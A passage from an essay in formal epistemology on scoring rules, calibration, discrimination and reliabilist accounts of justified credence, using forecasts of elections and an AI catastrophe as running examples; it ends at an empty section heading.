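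John Norton, a philosopher of science, makes this into an objection in *Scoring rules*. He points out that the argument fails if the exponent in the Brier score is changed from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99. For example, if exactly one of three possibilities is true and the exponent is 2.01, a person who gives each possibility 0.335 scores slightly better than one who gives each a third, whichever possibility is true, although her credences add up to 1.005. Norton concludes that the argument is circular, because someone who insists on the exponent 2 has already decided in favour of probabilities.

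Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They consider scoring rules with exponents of 3/2 and 3. Both seem to reward accuracy, since they give a perfect score to someone who is certain of every truth and a better score to anyone who moves closer to the truth. But a person who knows that the chance of an event is 0.7 expects her best score from a credence of about 0.845 under the first rule and 0.604 under the second. They suggest that the first might suit people who ought to take risks, such as stockbrokers, and the second people who ought to avoid them, such as doctors. The choice of rule matters greatly for small probabilities. Ruth would do best by moving from 10 percent to 1.2 percent under the first rule, and Martin by moving from 1 percent to 9.1 percent under the second, so each would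 end up close to the other's original figure.

Joyce defends propriety by arguing, in an adaptation of Allan Gibbard, that a person cannot sensibly hold credences while expecting other credences to be better. He compares her to someone who believes "X, but I don't believe X". He adds that any coherent credence could be the right one, since a person who knows only that the chance of X is 0.7 should have a credence of 0.7 in X. A scoring rule that always made her expect to do better with another number would exclude 0.7 whatever her evidence. Hájek objected that some propositions, such as those about the chances themselves, may not have chances. Joyce's argument can still work if the same scoring formula applies to every proposition, because then a single biased coin is enough to show that 0.7 can be the right credence.

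Another defence starts from Ramsey's idea that a credence should match the proportion of cases that turn out true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes how Robert Williams and Pettigrew turned this into a test. If a person has to give the same credence to every proposition in a set, a good measure of accuracy should give her the best score when that credence equals the share that are true. Among continuous measures that add up the scores of individual credences, the strictly proper ones are exactly those that pass. Twelve of Ruth's 20 forecasts of 0.7 came true. The best single credence for all 20 would have been 0.6, the share that came true, under the Brier score, but 1 under the linear score.

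This test is the more useful defence for a reliabilist because it does not rely on anyone's expectations about her own credences. But it assumes that credences should match frequencies, and Daoust and Côté-Bouchard could reply that matching frequencies is a second value alongside closeness to the truth.

### Is it irrational to hold dominated credences?

Even with a proper rule, one can ask whether a person must give up credences because others dominate them. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson describe someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and who has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) notes that under the Brier score, every pair that dominates hers has a credence in heads other than 0.7. To adopt one, she would have to give up a credence that matches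 the known chance.

The obvious correction, keeping 0.7 for heads and lowering tails to 0.3, does not dominate her credences. If the coin lands tails, the corrected pair's total score is 0.98, while hers is 0.65. The corrected pair has the better expected score calculated with the known chance, 0.42 against 0.51. Pettigrew uses comparisons of this kind to derive the rule about matching chances. Dominance therefore shows that her credences need changing, but determining which coherent pair she should adopt requires a further principle about chances.

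Aaron Bronfman raised a different difficulty in unpublished work. Different proper rules may identify different sets of credences as the ones that dominate a person's own, and a change that is safe under one rule may risk a very bad score under another. If she has no reason to prefer one rule, she might reasonably keep the credences she has. Another difficulty arises when her credences affect the facts. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether a proposition is true. He makes it true if she has a credence of 0.8 in it and 0.1 in its negation. Otherwise, he makes it false if her credence in it is above 0.5 and true if it is not. She is more accurate with the incoherent pair than with any coherent one. Joyce and Pettigrew respond by limiting the dominance rule to cases where credences have no such influence. Other philosophers keep the rule for credences and reject it only for actions, while some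 give up the accuracy argument altogether.

Pruss concludes from the debate over propriety that the accuracy arguments provide some evidence for the probability axioms, but not very much. He thinks that a person who rejects the axioms, and has another way of making decisions with incoherent credences, has plausible replies to these arguments. A person who already accepts the axioms can still use proper rules to compare forecasters, since everyone she compares will then be coherent.

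### When the Brier and log scores disagree

Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper, and they can rank forecasters differently. Suppose Ruth gives each of 20 events a probability of 0.10, Martin gives each 0.01, and one of the events happens.

| Average score | Ruth | Martin | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.0500 | 0.0491 | Martin |
| Log (higher is better) | −0.215 | −0.240 | Ruth |

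The actual frequency, 5 percent, lies between their forecasts. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the two rules give different weights to the decisions people might base on the forecasts.

Suppose a person loses a dollar each time one of the events happens, but can insure against each event beforehand. She buys the insurance whenever its price is below her credence. At a price of 3 cents, Ruth buys it on all 20 questions and pays 60 cents, while Martin never buys it and loses a dollar. At 8 cents, Ruth pays $1.60 and Martin again loses a dollar. So Ruth's forecasts lead to better decisions at prices between 1 and 5 cents, and Martin's do at prices between 5 and 10 cents. Below 1 cent and above 10 cents, they make the same decisions.

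The statistician Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, under mild conditions, every proper score is a weighted total of such losses over all possible prices. The Brier score gives every price t the same weight, 2. The log score gives it 1/[t(1 − t)], which is about 101 at one cent, 11 at ten cents and 4 at fifty cents. With the Brier weights, Ruth gains 0.032 from the prices below 5 cents and loses 0.050 on those above, so Martin scores better. With the log weights, she gains 0.826 and loses 0.334, so she scores better. The log score is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities, which matters for testing forecasts of rare events.

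Benjamin Levinstein uses the theorem to give accuracy a practical meaning. If a person values credences by how well she expects them to guide her decisions, her measure of value will be a proper scoring rule. This is another reason to accept propriety, though it doesn't suit Joyce, who wanted an argument free of practical concerns. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) applies the same approach to classifiers, including medical ones. The paper reconciles the Brier score with decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a diagnostic model is useful at the thresholds where doctors would act.

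Some philosophers and statisticians think one rule is simply better. Bickel argues for the log score when the ranking of forecasters matters. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis argued in 2016 that the Brier score can get worse when a person learns something true. For example, a detective gives the real culprit a probability of 1/7 and two innocent suspects 3/7 each. She then rules out one of the innocent suspects and keeps the other two probabilities in proportion, so they become 1/4 and 3/4. Her total Brier score worsens from 1.10 to 1.125, while her log score improves from −1.95 to −1.39. Dunn replies in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others, and that Fallis and Lewis ignore this.

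### Coherent but inaccurate

The dominance argument compares an incoherent person with a corrected version of herself. It doesn't show that she is less accurate than other people who are coherent. If it rains, someone who had a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain gets a total Brier score of 0.05, while someone with coherent credences of 0.1 and 0.9 gets 1.62.

Expected accuracy does not help us choose between Ruth and Martin either. Ruth expects a Brier score of 0.0900 for her own forecast of an AI catastrophe and 0.0981 for Martin's. Martin expects 0.0099 for his own and 0.0180 for hers. Each expects the other to do worse by 0.0081, and any two coherent people who disagree about a probability will likewise each expect the other to do worse. A reliabilist needs evidence of how accurate Ruth's and Martin's credences tend to be, though Dunn objects to using average scores to measure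 reliability.

Martin's low expected score mostly reflects how close his forecast is to 0. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 99 percent probability also expects a score of 0.0099. If the century ends without a catastrophe, Martin will score 0.0001 and the other person will score 0.9801.

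## Discrimination: telling cases apart

A good average Brier score can come from skill or from easy questions. Suppose a man gives each of 1,000 unlikely events a probability of 0.01, and ten of them happen. His score is 0.0099, far better than the 0.166 that Ruth gets for her 100 settled forecasts, and he is perfectly calibrated. But he gave the ten events that happened the same probability as the 990 that didn't, so he shows no discrimination, which is the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Statisticians separate discrimination from calibration by splitting the Brier score into parts.

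### Splitting the Brier score

In a group of forecasts that share the stated probability b, let r be the share that came true. Each of those scores (1 − b)² and each of the others scores b², so the group's average is

r(1 − b)² + (1 − r)b² = (r − b)² + r(1 − r)

This is the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's credence. Averaging over all the groups, with more weight for larger ones, gives

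Brier score = Σ (nⱼ/N)(rⱼ − bⱼ)² + Σ (nⱼ/N) rⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

The sum containing bⱼ is the calibration score, and the other sum is the refinement score. Lower is better for both. A group adds nothing to the refinement score if its events all turned out the same way, and it adds most if half of them happened. Foster and Hart compare forecasting to sorting events into bins and then putting a label on each bin. The refinement score depends only on the sorting, since it does not contain the labels bⱼ.

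Ruth's calibration score was 0.004 and her refinement score is 0.162, so almost all of her Brier score comes from events to which she gave the same number and which turned out differently. Some of that reflects her questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided refinement further, using the base rate r̄, the share of all the events that happened:

Refinement = r̄(1 − r̄) − Σ (nⱼ/N)(rⱼ − r̄)²

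The term r̄(1 − r̄) is called uncertainty, and the sum is called resolution. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in a forecaster's groups lie from the base rate, so higher is better. The formula holds because the group frequencies average r̄, and the average of their squares exceeds r̄² by their variance.

Murphy's own derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same three parts by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts. For Ruth's questions they are:

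| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ruth's own | 0.166 |
| Ruth's, with each number replaced by its group's truth-ratio | 0.162 |
| The base rate, 0.4, every time | 0.240 |

Her calibration score, 0.004, is the amount she would gain from correct labels. Her resolution, 0.078, is the amount by which her sorting would beat the base rate if correctly labelled. The uncertainty, 0.240, is the score of someone who knows only the base rate. For the man with the 1,000 unlikely events, uncertainty is 0.0099 and resolution is 0, so his whole score comes from the questions. As the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out, the uncertainty term does not depend on the quality of the forecasts.

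Murphy's vocabulary can confuse epistemologists, because statisticians call the calibration term "reliability" and count a reliability of 0 as perfect. Dunn thinks this term also measures reliability in the philosophers' sense, but that is a philosophical claim, and the shared name is not evidence for it.

The base rate can also be too easy a standard. Siegert examined 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score related to the Brier score but suited to quantities. The forecasts' resolution was 0.079 relative to the average climate. But summers were getting warmer, and a simple formula based on the previous summer predicted temperatures better than the average climate did. Relative to that formula, the forecasts' resolution was only 0.043. Much of an election forecaster's resolution might likewise come from a rule of thumb, such as expecting the favourite to win.

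### Broken fingers and burglar alarms

Dunn illustrates the difference between calibration and discrimination with 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 of whom have a break. One doctor looks only for swelling and gives every patient a 0.7 probability of a break. Another also asks about pain, and gives 0.5 to the 50 patients with little pain, of whom 25 have a break, and 0.9 to the 50 with a lot of pain, of whom 45 do. Both doctors are perfectly calibrated. The refinement score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the doctor who ignores pain, and ½(0.5 × 0.5) + ½(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.17 for the one who asks about it.

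The difference matters for treatment. Suppose a needless splint does three units of harm and an untreated break does two, so that a splint is worthwhile when the probability of a break is above 0.6. The doctor who ignores pain splints all 100 fingers, 30 of them needlessly, for a total harm of 90. Her colleague splints only the 50 painful fingers, five of them needlessly, and leaves 25 breaks untreated, for a total harm of 15 + 50 = 65.

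This looks like an objection to Dunn's view that calibration measures reliability, because that view implies the two methods are equally reliable. He assumes here that the 70 percent is a stable feature of such patients and not an accident of this group. He replies, as he did about the belief that a tiger is or isn't coming, that a method can be perfectly reliable and still give little information. But he concedes that a doctor who could use either method would be better justified in using the one that takes account of pain, because it draws on all the same evidence and more. So calibration alone does not determine which credence a person should have.

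In his other case, the less calibrated method is the better one. Suppose a security system has a credence of 0.6 that there is a burglar when it detects a certain sound, and there is one 60 percent of the time. Or it could have a credence of 0.96 when it detects a certain shadow, and there is a burglar 95 percent of the time. The sound has the better calibration score, 0 against 0.0001, but a worse refinement score, 0.24 against 0.0475. If burglars are about equally likely to cause either signal, most people would choose the shadow.

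The shadow is not better for every purpose, though. Suppose calling armed guards is worthwhile only when the probability of a burglar is above 95.5 percent. An owner who trusts the shadow's 96 percent will call them every time and lose slightly on average, while an owner who relies on the sound will never call them. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) describes a case where miscalibration never outweighs the benefit of discrimination. It rains on half of all days, and a forecaster correctly says 0 or 100 percent on 99 percent of them. On the rest she says 49 percent when the frequency is 51, or 51 when it is 49. For every decision, she is at least as useful as someone who always says 50 percent. Her mistakes affect only choices that depend on whether the probability is just above or just below one half, and her correct forecasts help far more with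 those same choices.

### Discrimination and Goldman's "power"

In 1986 the reliabilist Goldman distinguished the reliability of a process from its power. Power is the capacity to produce many true beliefs, or to give true answers to a high share of the questions a person wants answered. Someone who believes only what she cannot doubt is very reliable but has little power. Dunn suggests that the refinement score measures something like power for credences.

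The match is partial because refinement measures only one of the two ways a process can leave a person uninformed. It measures how little information her credences carry, but leaves out the questions on which she has no credence. A forecaster who answers three questions out of 1,000, and gets each right with full confidence, has a perfect refinement score of 0.

Refinement scores are also better on easy questions, as one of Dunn's examples shows. A person has eleven possible answers to a question and no reason to prefer any of them. A well-calibrated process then gives one answer 0.5 and the other ten 0.05 each. The refinement score is about 0.066 (lower is better), which Dunn considers fairly good, and he concludes that the score reflects how informative a credence of 0.5 is here. But giving each answer 1/11 would already have scored 0.083, because ten of the eleven answers are bound to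 be false. The process improved on that by only about 0.017, which is its resolution. Resolution is therefore a better counterpart of power than refinement is.

### More informative for every decision

The doctor who asks about pain has an advantage that does not depend on the Brier score. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call one calibrated forecaster at least as refined as another if the second's forecasts could be reproduced from the first's, using chance if necessary but no further information about the events. Anyone who sees the forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 can replace them all with 0.7. The reverse is impossible, because tossing a coin to turn each 0.7 into 0.5 or 0.9 would produce two groups with breaks in about 70 percent of each, and neither number would be calibrated.

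Under this condition, the more refined forecasts can support decisions at least as good as the less refined ones, whatever is at stake, because a person who has them can always imitate someone with the less refined ones. The statistician David Blackwell had proved the converse in the early 1950s. If one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision, it can reproduce the other in this way.

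One way to check the condition is to calculate, for each probability t, the average amount by which a forecaster's probabilities fall below t, counting those above t as 0. For every t, the more refined forecaster's average must be at least as large as the other's. At t = 0.7, the average is 0.1 for the doctor who asks about pain and 0 for her colleague. Roughly, the more refined of two calibrated forecasters spreads her probabilities further towards 0 and 1. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) extends the result to forecasts of quantities.

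Many pairs of calibrated forecasters fail the condition in both directions. Suppose a third doctor looks for a visible deformity. He finds one in 25 of the 100 patients, all of whom have a break, and says 1 for them. He says 0.6 for the other 75, of whom 45 have a break. If a splint is worthwhile only when the probability of a break is above 0.95, someone using his forecasts would splint the 25 patients with a deformity, but someone using the forecasts based on pain would splint nobody. If a splint is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 0.55, someone using his forecasts would splint everybody, but the forecasts based on pain would allow them to spare some patients a splint.

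The Brier and log scores do rank these two doctors, but in opposite orders. The Brier score favours the doctor who asks about pain (0.17 against 0.18, where lower is better), while the log score favours the one who looks for deformity (−0.505 against −0.509, where higher is better). Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, found a similar conflict between the Brier score and another proper rule. They also proved that if forecasts become perfectly calibrated in the long run by the Brier measure, they do so under every proper rule whose scores are bounded. So all such rules can give the same answer about who is better calibrated in the long run even when they differ about who discriminates better.

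### Correcting the numbers

An expert who is calibrated but does not discriminate can offer only the base rate. DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to someone who already knows the base rate. But the base rate is sometimes unknown, and then the forecaster can be useful. Nobody knows how often civilizations that build advanced AI suffer a catastrophe, for example, and a person who did know would be worth consulting even if she could not say which ones would.

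An expert who discriminates well but is badly calibrated can be more valuable than one who is calibrated but discriminates poorly, because other people can correct her numbers. If a forecaster always says 90 percent before rain and 10 percent before sun, anyone who knows this can read her numbers as 100 and 0 and never be wrong. The same correction would work if she had the two numbers the wrong way round. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that replacing a miscalibrated forecaster's numbers with the true frequencies improves her score under every strictly proper scoring rule. Poor discrimination cannot be corrected this way, because changing the number assigned to a group of events does not separate those that happen from those that do not.

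Foster and Hart showed that one can make the correction before the record ends, by replacing each day's forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, this lowers her Brier score by at least her calibration score, whatever the weather.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an AI system that classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not with 94 percent accuracy. Its probabilities were too far from 0 and 1 for a system that was so often right. The researchers used a formula to move them closer, which reduced the calibration score from 0.036 to 0.005 and left the accuracy unchanged.

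They also found that people can improve their calibration without improving their discrimination. They showed different versions of the system's output to three groups of 100 novices, then tested them without it. Only the novices who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with their average score falling from about 0.063 to 0.041. These novices were not clearly better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. They had apparently learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells they could be more certain about. The experiment covered one task in a single session, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts.

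Correcting the numbers works less well when there are few outcomes. Replacing Ruth's 0.7 with 0.6 because 12 of 20 events happened might only reproduce chance variation. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that a decomposition calculated from a sample overstates how good the score could be after recalibration. Correction can also make forecasts less useful for some decisions even while it reduces the calibration error. Feng and colleagues tried six common methods on language models' forecasts of weather and Bitcoin prices, and several often had this effect.

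The method fails for a single event. A group containing only the AI catastrophe forecast has a truth-ratio of 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. Either way, Ruth, Martin and anyone else would get a refinement score of 0, as if they all discriminated perfectly. Relabelling would change both 0.10 and 0.01 to 1 after a catastrophe, or to 0 after a century without one. Either correction would only record what had happened, too late to be used as a forecast.

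The alternative to fitting a correction to outcomes is to adopt one from previous experience or expert advice, as Han and Budescu (2022) note in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. A common formula raises a forecaster's odds to some power, where a power above 1 makes her forecasts more extreme and one below 1 makes them less so. For two economists forecasting the same inflation figure, the powers that worked best in hindsight were 0.62 and 3.91. These powers would change Ruth's 10 percent to about 20 percent and 0.02 percent, respectively.

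Of the events to which Ruth gave a 10 percent chance, 15 percent happened. A reader could therefore adjust her 10 percent forecast of an AI catastrophe to 15 percent, but only by assuming that she makes the same kind of error about AI as about elections and prices. There are no outcomes of AI catastrophes to check that assumption against.

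## Reliabilist theories of justified credence

In *What is justified credence?*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aafira and Halim, who are both 90 percent confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that days like today have been followed by a sunny day about nine times in ten. Halim is confident only because he likes the sun. Since their credences are equal, they will get the same score under any scoring rule, whatever the weather, but only Aafira's credence seems justified.

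A reliabilist explains this by how each of them arrived at 90 percent. That explanation requires an account of what makes a way of forming credences reliable, and the main candidates are calibration and average accuracy.

### Calibration in actual and nearby cases

Dunn measures the reliability of a process by its calibration score, counting nearby possible cases as well as actual ones because a process can do well in the actual cases by luck. In his example, a crazy professor lies to the first student who asks him a question each day, tells the truth to the second, and keeps alternating. Jane often asks him questions and, by chance, has always been an even-numbered visitor, so he has always told her the truth. Her method is still unreliable, because she could easily have come one place earlier or later. When choosing nearby cases, Dunn varies what is accidental, such as Jane's place in the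 queue, and holds fixed what is not, such as the professor's habit. He also holds the process itself fixed, so it doesn't matter what would happen if Jane asked other students instead.

For outright beliefs, this measure agrees with the truth-ratio. If an outright belief counts as a credence of 1, a birdwatcher whose beliefs are true 92 percent of the time has a calibration score of (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064, and the score improves whenever the truth-ratio rises.

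An alternative is to measure reliability by the average Brier score. Dunn argues against this with an example about birds. One process detects a blue patch in a tree and gives a credence of 0.95 that a blue jay is there. Another detects a red patch and gives a credence of 0.7 that a cardinal is there, because red patches are sometimes berries. Both credences match the frequencies. A third process, the timid one, detects the same blue patches as the first but gives a credence of only 0.6 that a blue jay is there.

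| Process | Credence | How often the bird is there | Average Brier score | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Cardinal | 0.70 | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Timid blue jay | 0.60 | 95% | 0.17 | 0.1225 |

Lower is better in the last two columns. The timid process has a better average Brier score than the cardinal process. So if a low average Brier score makes a process reliable, and reliability makes credences justified, then a credence of 0.6 in a blue jay is better justified than one of 0.7 in a cardinal. Dunn finds this absurd, since 0.7 is exactly right for a red patch and 0.6 is far too low for a blue one. Changing the scoring rule does not help. Under the log score, where higher is better, the timid process still scores better, averaging −0.53 to the cardinal process's −0.61.

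Average scores, however, favour processes whose credences are near 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated process that always gives 0.6 has an average Brier score of 0.24, while one that always gives 0.9 has 0.09. Dunn thinks a measure of reliability should allow a process that gives middling credences to be as reliable as one that gives high credences, just as less informative outright beliefs can be true as often as more informative ones.

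A defender of average scores could accept the bird example and blame reliabilism for the absurd result. Dunn replies that this would refute reliabilism too easily. The usual objections to reliabilism are that there are many ways to describe a process, and that a process can be reliable or unreliable without the believer knowing it. Neither applies here, because we can suppose the birdwatcher knows exactly how each process works and the right description of each is clear.

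Or the defender could insist that the timid credence is better justified, because reliabilists already accept that a person in a bad situation may have few justified beliefs. Dunn answers that credences differ from outright beliefs. Someone with only a weak signal cannot make an outright belief more reliable by holding it less firmly, but she can lower her credence to suit the signal. The cardinal process does this, and no other credence would be a better response to a red patch.

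Dunn's answers are convincing against using the average score by itself. But a defender could instead compare each process's average score with the best average possible from the same signal. The cardinal process achieves the best average for a red patch, 0.21. The best average for a blue patch is 0.0475, and the timid process's average is worse by 0.1225. This shortfall equals its calibration score, because changing the credence given to all blue patches leaves the refinement score unchanged.

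Dunn himself stops short of saying that every reliable credence is justified, because of cases like the calibrated doctor who ignores her patients' pain.

### Grounds and total evidence

Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016), considers three simple theories before offering a fourth. The first is that a credence is justified if it comes from a process whose credences tend to match objective probabilities. Tang's counterexample is Jack, who knowingly asserts truths 60 percent of the time and falsehoods the other 40 percent. Someone who knows this about Jack, and has no other evidence, should give each of his claims a credence of 0.6, but this never matches the claim's objective probability, which is always 1 or 0.

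The other two theories use calibration and the average Brier score. Against calibration, Tang describes a forecaster who knows that it rains on 20 percent of days and says 20 percent every morning, ignoring her weather data. Against the Brier score, Tang points out that any process producing middling credences must have an average above 0, so on this theory its credences could never be perfectly justified. But someone who sees only the silhouette of a horse may be entirely right to be unsure that it is a horse. Tang compares this with decision theory, where the most rational choice does not always turn out best.

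Tang thinks all three theories fail because they pay too little attention to the evidence behind a credence. The remedy comes from the philosopher William Alston, who judged a belief by its ground, meaning the features of a person's evidence that actually shape the belief. On Tang's theory, a credence of x in a proposition is justified if and only if:

1. it rests on a ground, and the objective probability of the proposition given that ground is approximately x; and
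2. the person has no more inclusive ground on which that probability is not approximately x.

A credence of 0.6 in Jack's latest claim passes because claims with that ground are true 60 percent of the time. The forecaster fails the second condition because she has weather data that would give a different probability. That condition also rules out a high credence that an elephant is nearby if the person remembers taking a drug that makes people hallucinate elephants.

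Tang uses "objective probability" to mean a hypothetical frequency, which is how often the proposition would be true in a range of similar cases, including imagined ones. Which imagined cases to count for an event that can happen only once is a separate problem. Tang avoids physical chances because, according to some philosophers, everything in a deterministic world has a chance of 0 or 1. Using degrees of evidential support would also be risky, because if they just mean how confident a person ought to be, the theory explains justification in terms of itself.

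The theory combines reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that justification depends on a person's evidence. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) finds that many such combinations either fail to solve reliabilism's problems or give up what made reliabilism attractive, but is cautiously optimistic that one can work.

Pettigrew tests Tang's second condition with an urn containing 100 numbered balls, half of them white. A woman draws a ball and sees that it is white and numbered 73. She pays attention only to the number, and has a credence of 0.5 that ball 73 is white. Her credence matches the probability given the number alone, but she has also seen the colour, and the probability given both facts is close to 1. The second condition correctly implies that her credence is unjustified. In the 2017 draft of *What is justified credence?*, Pettigrew accepted this condition and added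 a version of it to Dunn's theory.

He later found a counterexample. Someone rolls a fair die, and a friend who has seen the result tells Anna that it is less than 4 and also that it is greater than 1. He tells Ben that it is either 2 or 3. Anna and Ben now have the same information. Each has a credence of 0.5 that the number is even, based only on the fact that the die is fair.

| What the person knows about the number | Probability that it is even |
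|---|---|
| Nothing, except that the die is fair | 1/2 |
| Less than 4 | 1/3 |
| Greater than 1 | 3/5 |
| 2 or 3 | 1/2 |

Ben's credence passes Tang's test because the probability is one half given each of his grounds. Anna's credence fails because she also has the ground "less than 4", given which the probability is one third. Pettigrew sees no reason to treat them differently, and concludes that Tang's second condition conflates two kinds of justification. A credence is *doxastically* justified if it matches the probability given the ground it is based on, and *propositionally* justified if it matches the probability given the person's most inclusive ground. Anna's and Ben's credences are justified in both ways. The woman with the urn has only doxastic justification for her credence of 0.5.

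This treats Anna and Ben alike, but it is odd to call the woman justified in any sense when she can see that the ball is white. One could require both kinds of justification, which would rule out her credence and allow Anna's and Ben's. But their justification would then depend partly on luck, because the information they ignored happened not to change the probability.

Both versions allow people with different evidence to disagree and still be justified. Someone who knows only that a die shows less than 4 is justified in having a credence of 1/3 that the number is even, while someone who knows only that it shows more than 1 should have a credence of 3/5. So Ruth's 10 percent and Martin's 1 percent for an AI catastrophe could both be justified if they know different things. If they have the same total evidence, the probability given that evidence cannot be both exactly 10 percent and exactly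 1 percent.

However, the objective probability could be approximately equal to both credences, which matters when probabilities are small. Tang says that how close a credence must be to the objective probability depends on context, and mentions gaps of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as possible limits. With a limit of 0.1, Ruth and Martin would both be justified if the probability were anywhere from 0 to 0.11. With a limit of 0.01, at most one of them could be. A theory therefore needs a strict limit, or one based on ratios instead of differences, to distinguish between them.

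Tang also suggests that a credence is better justified the closer it is to the objective probability. In *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, Zhao (2022) argues that this does not properly explain degrees of justification. Zhao proposes, again drawing on Alston, that a person's own perspective can strengthen the justification of a credence as well as defeat it. Suppose two people give rain a credence of 0.7 because of the same barometer reading, and it rains after 70 percent of such readings. Only one of them has checked that the barometer works. Both credences match the frequency, so they are equally well justified on Tang's measure, but the person who checked can be better justified on Zhao's proposal.

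### Why match a probability?

Pettigrew mainly objects that Dunn and Tang don't explain why justified credences are worth having, which he calls the connection problem. A credence could match many quantities, including the proportion of people with the same ground who have formed any credence on the matter. Nobody cares about matching that proportion, so a theory needs to explain why matching the frequency of truth matters.

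One possible explanation is that calibration is valuable in itself. Pettigrew rejects this because credences of 0.99 in a truth and 0.01 in its negation are obviously better than credences of 0.5 in each, but get a worse calibration score.

Dunn had offered other reasons to care about calibration. A juror may want to know whether a witness who is 60 percent sure that the attacker had brown hair is justified in that credence. If reliability meant a low average Brier score, a moderate report like this would tend to count as poorly justified. Calibration might also help to determine what a person's evidence is. Richard Jeffrey's version of Bayesianism allows evidence to be uncertain. A process that recognizes shapes might supply a credence of 0.7 that an object is square, and Dunn suggests that this output could count as evidence if the process is well calibrated. These are good reasons to want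 calibrated sources, because other people can rely on their numbers as stated, but they do not show what a person gains from having a calibrated credence herself.

In Pettigrew's theory, a credence is doxastically justified if, given the ground it rests on, no other credence in the same proposition has a much higher expected accuracy. He calculates the expectation from objective probabilities, so a person cannot justify her credence just by being confident that it is accurate.

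Pettigrew first applies the idea to outright beliefs. Suppose that being right is worth R, being wrong costs W, and suspending judgment is worth 0. If the probability of a proposition is p, believing it has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W, which is better than suspending judgment when p > W/(R + W). If being wrong is four times as bad as being right is good, a belief is justified when its probability is above 0.8. Goldman had left the threshold for reliability vague, and Pettigrew derives one from how much a person minds being wrong. He assumes that W is greater than R, because otherwise believing both a proposition and its negation would be at least as good as suspending judgment on both.

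### How the three theories coincide

Pettigrew proves that the three theories agree about which credences are justified. His proof begins by adapting Dunn's theory, because any credence could be the output of many processes, depending on how finely one describes them, and some would be better calibrated than others. Pettigrew borrows a solution from Juan Comesaña, who identifies a process partly by the ground it uses. The relevant process is then "giving credence x to proposition X on ground g".

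This process produces only one credence, x, so its calibration score is (r − x)², where r is the share of nearby cases with ground g in which X is true. If objective probabilities are hypothetical frequencies over the same cases, r is the objective probability of X given g. The process is then well calibrated exactly when x is close to that probability, which is Tang's first condition.

The rest of the proof connects this condition with accuracy. Let p be the objective probability of X given g, and let s(1, x) and s(0, x) be the accuracy of a credence of x when X is true and when it is false. The expected accuracy of x is

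p · s(1, x) + (1 − p) · s(0, x)

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, expected accuracy is highest only when the credence x equals the objective probability p.

Pettigrew also allows credences that are nearly the best, so he has to show that these are the ones close to p. This is simple for the Brier score, because the expected score of a credence x falls short of the best by (x − p)². A credence whose expected score is within 0.01 of the best is therefore within 0.1 of p.

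For other rules, he assumes that accuracy changes continuously with the credence, so credences very close to p have nearly the best expected accuracy. No others do. Among the credences that differ from p by at least 0.1, one has the highest expected accuracy, by continuity, and its expected accuracy is still lower than p's by some definite amount, by strict propriety. Any credence whose expected accuracy falls short of p's by less than this amount must therefore be within 0.1 of p. The same argument works for any other distance.

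Pettigrew concludes that Dunn and Tang identify the right credences but for the wrong reason. In his view, a justified credence matches a frequency, but its expected accuracy justifies it. He can therefore value accuracy and still agree with Dunn about the birds. He compares different credences about the same patch, never a credence about a blue patch with one about a red patch. A credence of 0.7 has the best expected score for a red patch, while 0.6 is much worse than 0.95 for a blue one.

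The proof depends on strict propriety. Under the linear score, Aafira would be justified only if she were certain of sunshine, and under Daoust and Côté-Bouchard's rule with an exponent of 3/2, she would need to be almost certain. In both cases, Pettigrew's theory would no longer agree with Tang's.

So Pettigrew has to defend strict propriety. He could argue that a good measure of accuracy must give the best score to a credence that matches the share of truths, but this would make his answer to the connection problem circular. It assumes that matching frequencies is good, which is what the appeal to accuracy was meant to explain. Joyce's argument, that a person cannot sensibly hold a credence while expecting a different one to be more accurate, does not have this problem.

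The proof also assumes that all three theories count the same cases. Tang imagines a student, Ida, who is 90 percent sure that Darwin was born in 1809 because her biology teacher said so. If only cases about this date count, the frequency of truth is 1 or 0. Tang therefore includes other things the teacher says about Darwin, and counts Ida's credence as justified if about 90 percent of them are true. Pettigrew's process keeps the proposition fixed, so the theories can give different results for Ida unless his process also covers the teacher's other claims about Darwin.

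### Average accuracy over similar worlds

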